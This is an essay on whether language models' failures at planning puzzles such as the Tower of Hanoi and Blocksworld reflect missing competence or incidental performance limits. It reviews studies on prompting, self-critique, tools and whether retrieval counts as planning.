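When a language model gets lost in a maze, it may be unable to plan, or something about the test may have kept it from using an ability it has. People's mistakes are ambiguous in the same way. Someone who knows long multiplication can still get the product of two ten-digit numbers wrong. She has to do 100 single-digit multiplications, and if she gets each one right 99% of the time, her chance of getting them all right is 37%. With two three-digit numbers, which take nine multiplications, her chance is 91%, though she knows the method equally well in both cases.

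Cognitive scientists distinguish a person's competence, which is what she knows, from her performance, which is what she does on a particular occasion. The distinction comes from linguistics, where Chomsky (1965) wanted a theory of what an ideal speaker knows about her language, leaving aside limited memory, distraction and slips. Real speakers lose track of a sentence with several clauses nested inside each other, but that doesn't show they are missing a rule of grammar.

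### Fair tests for infants, chimpanzees and machines

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should treat machines the way psychologists treat infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something, which suggests they expected the floating object to fall.

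A fairer test can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or, where neither is possible, choosing a task that suits each. In one of his examples, image-recognition programs confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. No person would describe the patterns that way, but the programs could only choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, showing them a pattern with the program's label and one or more others, such as "bagel" and "starfish". People chose the program's label more often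 than chance would predict. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision* challenges their analysis, though its own re-analysis still found above-chance agreement between people and the programs. The result means that part of the strangeness came from the fixed list, not that people see a crossword puzzle in the pattern.

Firestone also describes a machine failure that persisted in a fair test. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. People and networks had the same labels to choose from, and blurred human eyesight couldn't explain why people did better. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still near chance after a million examples.

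### Instructions and ways of asking

In an early comparison from 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled the grammar of difficult nested sentences better than language models did, but unequal instructions may explain the result. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although two other nouns come in between. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes Andrew Lampinen's observation that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen the sentences with no introduction. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

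A few examples seem too little to have taught the models the grammar, so they more likely revealed that the models already knew it. Anyone who objects that the examples did teach it would have to say the same of the people's training. But nobody had tested people on the deepest sentences, so the results on those sentences show only that the models could handle them.

The way a researcher asks a question can also hide a language model's knowledge. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate the probability it assigns to a whole sentence without asking it anything. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, used this method to compare more and less demanding tests of the same ability. Their 13 models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) and are small and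 old by current standards.

| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Did the gap between tests shrink reliably in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of possible answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | No |
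| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Measure the word's probability after the passage | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Recognising correct grammar | Ask which of two sentences is better | Compare the two sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

(A small p means that chance alone would rarely produce such a strong result.)

For example, a model could assign a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to "Rachelle had bought that chairs" but fail the more demanding test of identifying the correct sentence when asked. The gap between the two kinds of test was generally smaller in larger models, though this pattern was weaker in some model families, and in Pythia the gap hardly changed with size. When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten points during its training, the less demanding tests revealed its abilities earlier.

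They admit that their idea of an extra demand is informal, and this matters most for the tests that supplied possible answers. A solver choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing. If she were shown two plans for the Tower of Hanoi and asked which was valid, she could also answer correctly by checking each move against the rules, without being able to find a plan herself. Such a test removes an extra demand, but it no longer measures whether she can find a plan.

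### Judging machines by an ideal human

Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways people judge models unfairly by human standards. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a failure always shows a missing competence, when something incidental may have caused it. In their example, which closely resembles the renaming test, language models did well on puzzles about how one string of letters relates to another, but did worse when researchers shuffled the order of the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and his colleagues replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly. People have to keep count too, but they can look back at the alphabet as they go.

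The other mistake, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a machine's success because it used a method people don't use. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model can add if its method works for any numbers, even if no person adds that way. In the Tower of Hanoi, someone who moves the smallest disk round the pegs on every other turn can solve a tower of any height without forming the subgoals that psychologists associate with planning. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, she is competent at the puzzle. Whether she is planning depends on whether planning means finding a valid sequence of moves or mentally simulating one.

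Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* that critics often compare machines with an idealised person, a habit he calls anthropofabulation. Psychologists comparing children with chimpanzees made a similar mistake. They tested the children on a familiar adult's lap and the chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with a stranger, then treated the difference in scores as a difference between species.

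Buckner applies this to the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets many examples, because human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second. That makes 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy, and her brain may replay them in sleep, so Buckner counts tens of thousands of examples. This reply works less well for the board game Go. The program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, can't have played more than 50,000. He would have had to replay each of his games 2,000 times in his head to match AlphaGo's total.

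The same criticism applies to research that calls planning puzzles trivial for people without testing anyone. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that researchers tend to demand near-perfect accuracy from networks while ignoring people's slips. They could excuse slips in both or count them in both, but excusing only people's slips biases the comparison against the networks from the start.

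### An excuse for every failure

The distinction between competence and performance can also unfairly protect machines from criticism. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to succeed under ideal conditions, which is too generous unless we specify those conditions. For example, a program that moves disks at random will solve any Tower of Hanoi puzzle if it has unlimited time. If unlimited time counts as an ideal condition, the program is competent, and its failures under a time limit are only failures of performance.

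It is also hard to say which limits are incidental. Chomsky could set memory aside because he was studying knowledge of grammar, but a planner has to keep track of where her imagined moves have led. If a model gets the positions of the blocks wrong after four moves, its defenders may call this a memory problem and its critics an inability to plan. They could agree on everything the model does and still disagree about its competence. Buckner warns that people can define competences to suit their own side. He was mainly criticising sceptics who keep narrowing what counts as "real" learning, but an enthusiast can do the same by calling every weakness incidental.

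Success can also mislead, as when a student passes an exam by copying her neighbour's answers without understanding the subject. Millière and Rathkopf accept this and deny that a model with a giant table of memorised sums can add. A table of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 correct entries, but no entry for 100 plus 1. Similarly, someone who has memorised the usual 31 moves for the five-disk Tower of Hanoi looks like an expert as long as the disks start in the usual place. Those moves pass through only 32 of the 243 possible arrangements, so she would probably not know how to continue from a random one.

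One remedy is to define failure before testing. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for tasks that require working out an order from comparisons. It specifies a condition that a competent model must meet across the whole family of tasks, so failing to meet it counts against the model's competence. Any such condition must allow a stated number of slips, because people make them too and would otherwise fail.

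### Name the limit, remove it, predict the recovery

A claim of hidden competence becomes testable when its defender names what is holding the solver back, predicts how much performance should improve without it, and removes it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses models that miscount the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. If that explains the error, putting spaces between the letters should help. If the model still miscounts, the claim's defender needs another explanation or should give up the claim.

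Help given to test whether a solver knows the method must not do the work for her. Someone who knows long multiplication but makes slips should improve if she can check each step, while someone who doesn't know the method should not. With a calculator, both would get the right answer, so the result wouldn't show which of them knew the method.

People trying to solve the Tower of Hanoi in their heads may fail because they forget where the disks are. A display removes the need to remember. In experiments by Fansher and colleagues, many more people solved the five-disk puzzle with a display than without one. This is good evidence that many of the failures didn't come from an inability to solve the puzzle. It is weaker evidence that those people could already plan the solution, because a display also makes trial and error easier. In three earlier studies reported in *Solving the Tower of Hanoi*,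 people using a computer were more likely to succeed than people working mentally, but they made more moves. Researchers testing whether a display restores planning should therefore count moves as well as successes.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1. The models made one move at a time, and after each move they saw the new position and everything they had done so far. The program blocked illegal moves. The models began to fail at shorter towers than when they wrote the whole solution at once. If losing track of the disks had been the main problem, they should have coped with taller ones. They often returned to an earlier position and repeated the same moves from it.

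This counts against blaming memory for these two models' failures, but each result came from a single run, and both models are old. Su and colleagues also used the display only with the versions that don't reason at length before answering. They suggest that a model writing the whole solution at once can reproduce one it has memorised, which is harder when it has to choose each move separately. If so, the earlier successes made the models look more capable than they were.

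*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested whether small slips were the problem. It prompted models for one move at a time and repeated each question until one answer led by a set number of votes. With this help, models solved the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error.

Voting works when mistakes are occasional and independent. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with it, the chance that the right one is first to lead by k votes is

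1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.92 and k = 6, the vote is wrong about once in 2.3 million moves. But if p is 0.4, the vote is right only 8% of the time, which is worse than the 40% from asking once.

Both cases occur in practice. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) told models the correct strategy and then asked for each move separately. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move. In Checker Jumping, it got most moves right but was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones, where voting couldn't correct the errors. It did better on those moves when it wrote out the next eight moves before committing to one. With this change, it solved the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, whereas it failed beyond 11 when asked for single moves.

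So slips explain much of the failure on tall towers, but not all of the failure in Checker Jumping. Neither experiment shows that a model can find a plan, because the researchers supplied the strategy. A test matching the human one would omit the strategy and start the disks in a random arrangement, so that a memorised solution would seldom help. The model would try to solve some puzzles by writing the whole plan at once and others with a display and a record of its moves.

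People would need the same puzzles, practice and record. In the version without a display, they would also need pen and paper, because a reasoning model can write down every position it imagines, while Fansher's students had to remember theirs. If keeping track of the disks limits a solver, the display should help it finish more puzzles with few wasted moves. If it still keeps returning to earlier positions when it has the display, remembering where the disks were was not the main problem.

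## Does human reliance on memory answer the case against language models?

Kambhampati's case against language models sets retrieval against planning, yet much of what people call planning involves retrieval. Some defenders of language models conclude that his case proves too much. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that anyone who gets a plan by retrieval isn't planning.
2. People get most of their plans by retrieval.
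3. Then people seldom plan.
4. But people obviously do plan, and often. So the supposition is wrong, and retrieval can't disqualify a language model either.

I will call this the parity argument, because it applies the same standard to people and machines. The blogger Scott Alexander made an early version of it in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, a reply to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He read Marcus as arguing that GPT's silly mistakes showed it had no model of the world. Alexander answered that people don't have a proper one either, only "complicated messy thought patterns" that come close to one when they work well.

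*Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the argument from personal experience. Its author usually solves problems by going through strategies that worked on similar ones, and almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves without a mistake. The author would therefore be unable to reason by the standard some critics apply to language models.

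### What a shared failure can show

The parity argument has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that failing a large puzzle doesn't prove that a solver can't plan. Goedecke (2025) writes in *The Illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, "Reasoning for ten steps is still reasoning". A reader of the LessWrong essay imagines a secretary whose job test is to copy out *Crime and Punishment* in 15 minutes, with a pencil and five sheets of paper. She will fail because she has too little time and paper, even though she can copy.

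This is convincing for very long puzzles but less so for short ones. Goedecke accepts that the best objection to his essay is that models also failed early on puzzles with short solutions. Anyone would tire over a thousand moves, but that doesn't excuse a mistake at the fourth crossing in a river-crossing puzzle.

The strong version is that models plan as people do. The weak version doesn't support this, because two solvers can fail at the same task for different reasons. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display will probably both fail to multiply two ten-digit numbers exactly, the child by making a mistake and the calculator by running out of digits. The weak version doesn't even show that a model can plan, since a program that moves disks at random also fails on tall towers.

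To support the strong version, researchers would have to look at how models reach their plans, and the evidence so far is mixed. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* tested two open models on a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi, and both solved it about 95% of the time. Their reasoning traces contained six main patterns, including analogies, systematic search and strategies like those people use.

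Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a more uneven picture. They gave 11 fairly small models 1,040 questions about planning problems. Two separate abilities explained the results better than one did. One is judging single steps, such as whether an action is allowed and what it would change. The other is seeing the shape of the whole problem, such as which situations can never arise and what every valid plan must pass through. In the model that fitted best, the chance of a correct answer is

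P(correct) = σ(a₁ − d₁) × σ(a₂ − d₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the solver's two abilities, d₁ and d₂ are how much the question demands of each, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. A solver with a 95% chance on the first part and a 30% chance on the second answers correctly 28.5% of the time, and perfecting the first part would raise this only to 30%.

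Larger models and longer reasoning improved the judging of single steps but hardly affected the other ability. People may differ from models in how good they are at one compared with the other. Most of Welsh and Huizinga's students could say that the largest disk has to reach its peg first, which is the kind of fact these models found hard. This is only weak evidence, because the students had just had plenty of practice and nobody gave people Huang and colleagues' questions.

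### Checking one's own guesses

Kambhampati's reply to the parity argument doesn't depend on how often people rely on memory. He grants that people guess too, but says they can sometimes check and correct a guess. In 2024 he saw no basis for assuming that language models could do the same.

Checking a plan is usually easier than finding one. To check a Blocksworld plan, a person only has to see whether each action in turn is allowed, whereas finding the plan may take a search. Kambhampati argued that this difference wouldn't help a system that retrieves its verdicts the same way it retrieves its plans, because it would be guessing both times.

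The early evidence supported him. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a model that criticised its own plans solved 55 of 100 Blocksworld problems, only slightly more than without criticism. It solved 88 when a reliable checking program criticised the plans instead. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024) found that self-criticism often made a model's final answer worse than its first guess.

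Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. The model proposed a plan, then checked it action by action, writing out what each action required and what the world looked like afterwards. If it found a fault, it tried again, up to ten times.

| Problems | First attempt | Checking its own plans | With a reliable checking program |
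|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Deliveries by truck and plane | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |

(In the two Blocksworld rows, the model checked each plan five times and took a majority vote.)

On problems with misleading names, the model gained as much from checking its own plans as from having the reliable program check them. So its remaining failures on these problems came mostly from not finding a valid plan, rather than from failing to detect a bad one.

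However, the model needed to be told how to check its plans. On a set of slightly larger problems, full instructions raised its success rate from 55.7% to 79.5%. When Bohnet and colleagues removed the rules of the domain and the step-by-step procedure, and just asked it to verify the plan, the rate rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%. The researchers arguably supplied the part that matters, but people also learn how to check their work, often from a teacher who has to keep reminding them.

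Reasoning models often check their work without such instructions, and the checks can affect the answer. In *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, researchers corrected some mistaken checks in the traces and introduced errors into some correct ones, which affected how often the model reached the right solution. This is evidence that some models can correct their own guesses, but not that they do it as well as people or in every kind of task.

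### Should machines be better than people?

Marcus makes a different complaint in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*. He accepts that many people would go wrong on an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. But he thinks people often fail because they run out of memory, and that language models, which have gigabytes of it, "shouldn't have the same excuse".

People have enormous long-term memories, but they make mistakes because they can keep only a handful of items in mind at once. Gigabytes of storage are therefore the wrong measure for comparing them with language models. A model's closest equivalent to what a person keeps in mind is the text it is working on, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens and doesn't fade. Marcus is therefore right that limited memory doesn't excuse a model's errors as it does those of Fansher's students, who had to remember where the disks were. But a model's errors may still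 be excusable in the same way as those of a person working on paper, who can read every move she has written and still copy one down wrongly.

Marcus also argues that matching people isn't good enough. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he points out that cars have more stamina than people and calculators don't make arithmetic errors. He wants artificial general intelligence to combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers.

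It is sensible to want a machine that will run a power grid to be more reliable than a person, but that doesn't settle whether the machine plans. If planning required more than human reliability, no human could plan. The parity argument, that people rely on memory too, is about what counts as planning, while Marcus is talking about what is worth building, so both could be right.

People can become more reliable by slowing down and using an exact method with pencil and paper. Models can do something similar by writing a program. The LessWrong essay questions judging a model without its tools, since ordinary chatbots come with them. Marcus replies that a student who uses software in a calculus exam hasn't shown that she understands calculus, and that a model may just be fetching code from the web.

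His exam analogy is fair if the question is what the model can do by itself. But then people should have to give up their tools too, and those who took the Blocksworld test were advised to use pen and paper. Fetching code also can't explain every success with tools. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), language models turned each problem into a formal description that a classical planner could solve. GPT-5.4 with the planner solved every problem in three of four sets and more than 90% in the other. Two of the four sets had disguised names. The planner did the searching, but the model had to work out each problem's rules and goal to describe it correctly.

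Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the same problems with or without the help. These problems are easier than the ones Corrêa and colleagues used, but a model that solves nearly all of them alone isn't relying on a planner to do its searching.

Written notes may help some models less than they help people. Huang and colleagues gave models files for listing the situations they still had to explore, those they had visited and the dead ends. Eight models could use the files properly, but seven of them were no more accurate overall than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

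### Objecting to the process

Iman Mirzadeh, who led the Apple puzzle study with Parshin Shojaee, thinks the parity argument misses his point. He objected that the models' "process is not logical and intelligent", judging by their traces and their failure to benefit from being given the method. He told Marcus that he wasn't claiming people have no limits.

Pointing to people's failures is a weaker answer to this objection, because it concerns how the models work rather than where they fail. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that people want a system to be right for the right reason so that they can trust it. A solver who succeeds because a problem happens to resemble old ones may fail without warning on one that doesn't.

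But human problem solving can look illogical too. People would have looked hopeless in a trace of their first minutes on the monster puzzles, yet they went on to finish quickly and with few mistakes.

Mirzadeh's argument also assumes that a trace reveals the process, which Kambhampati's group disputes, so two of the best-known criticisms of reasoning models are in tension. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), the group trained small models to find routes through mazes, using traces from a standard search program. According to Quanta Magazine, replacing the correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones didn't make the models' answers worse. If a model can give the right answer after a nonsensical trace, a muddled trace is poor evidence that the process was muddled.

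Editing a trace and seeing what changes provides better evidence than reading it, and the results of such experiments are mixed. In the Tower of Hanoi task, the models' checks affected their answers. In four-in-a-row, deleting a model's deeper look-ahead hardly ever changed its move, which supports Mirzadeh's suspicion about those models in that game. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results reflected a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. That may be true, but OpenAI doesn't publish its models' raw traces, so outsiders can't easily check whether the models' reasoning process has improved along with their results.

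### Learning from less

The Tower of London solvers and the coffee-making network suggest that people also acquire their routines from far fewer examples than networks do. Language models can learn from a few examples in a prompt (Gemini 1.5 Pro's Blocksworld scores levelled off after about eight to sixteen), but only after training on an enormous amount of text.

This is a good reason to doubt the strong version of the parity argument, since it suggests that people and models learn in different ways. But models may still be able to plan once they have learned, just as a student who needs a thousand examples to learn long division can still do it afterwards.

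The amount of training does affect how much a success proves. Kambhampati remarks that language models, unlike people, don't have "a life on the side" to distract them from preparing for the test. It is therefore harder to find problems that are new to a model than problems that are new to a person.

### Three meanings of retrieval

So far I have let "retrieval" mean whatever each side wanted it to mean. It covers at least three things.

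| Meaning | Example | Is it planning? | Do people do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a stored plan | The courier drives her usual route | Not if planning means working out what to do | Constantly, in routines |
| Adapting a stored plan | An architect changes an old design for a new client | At least partly, because the changed parts have to fit together | Often, if they think of the right case |
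| Applying a learned method | A student uses goal recursion on a new arrangement of disks | Yes, because she works out moves she has never seen | Often, in skilled work |

The parity argument's first premise is that retrieval isn't planning, which is plausible for the courier but not for the student. Its second premise is that people get most of their plans by retrieval, which is plausible only if the architect and the student count as well. A commander at an unusual fire, for example, can't recall a complete plan, because he has never had one for that situation. Someone who accepts the first premise with only the courier in mind, and the second with the architect and the student in mind too, is using "retrieval" in two different senses.

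The argument still works against anyone who uses "retrieval" in the broad sense. If retrieval includes applying a learned method, it can't rule out planning, since the student applies a learned method and is clearly planning. To show that a model doesn't plan, a critic has to show that it only recalls stored plans or makes loose guesses that resemble them.

Language models do sometimes rely on memory. The LessWrong essay reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better on the three-pair River Crossing puzzle when the prompt used a traditional name for it, such as "jealous husbands", than when it referred to actors and agents. Sometimes the model's final answer was right even though its reasoning hadn't reached a solution, probably because it had memorised the answer.

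Kambhampati's own use of "retrieval" has become broader. In 2024 he used it to describe a system that rebuilds likely text word by word. A year later, *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) described the training of reasoning models as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". The model makes many attempts at a problem, a checking program picks out the successful ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. After enough rounds, the model needs fewer attempts to get a new problem right.

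This seems a good description, but the model may end up with something closer to a method than a stock of finished plans. People compile their reasoning too, as chess players do with their openings. Classical planners don't even invent their search method. They apply the one their programmers supplied to each new problem, so if applying a stored method isn't planning, classical planners don't plan either.

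Kambhampati could answer that a classical planner's method works, whereas a model only imitates such a method. He told Quanta Magazine that most of the time models "probably are not learning the algorithm". He now places reasoning models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. That position is reasonable, but it replaces the claim that models only retrieve with a claim about how general and reliable their methods are. Researchers can test this new claim by making problems larger or less familiar.

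### Saying that people seldom plan

A critic can also avoid the parity argument by accepting its third step. Perhaps people do seldom plan, and we should use the word only when somebody deliberately works out what to do. Schank and Abelson already distinguished scripts from planning, and on the narrower definition of planning as mental simulation, the courier on her two-hundredth trip isn't planning.

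This seems to me the critic's best reply, and the critic concedes less by making it than it first appears. People can plan deliberately even if they seldom do. The courier can work out a new route when a bridge is closed, even if that happens twice a year. Kambhampati compares language models to what Kahneman called System 1, the fast and automatic side of human thought, and he never denied that people rely on it heavily. He claimed that people also have a slower, deliberate side that language models lack, and evidence about how often people use that side doesn't contradict him.

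It is hard to say where deliberate planning begins, though. The fire commander who thought of a harness and rejected it combined recognition with a very short search. If that counts as planning, then a model that proposes a plan, checks it and replaces it is arguably planning too. If it doesn't count because the options came from memory, then very little human thought counts as planning.

A critic who says that reusing a remembered plan isn't planning also has to give up some evidence. She can't cite the ease with which people organise their days as proof that they have an ability models lack, because by her definition most of that isn't planning. A traveller who reuses last year's itinerary with new dates would not be planning, and neither would a language model that did it for her. To find out whether either of them could plan, the critic would have to give them a problem the old itinerary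 doesn't solve, such as a cancelled ferry.
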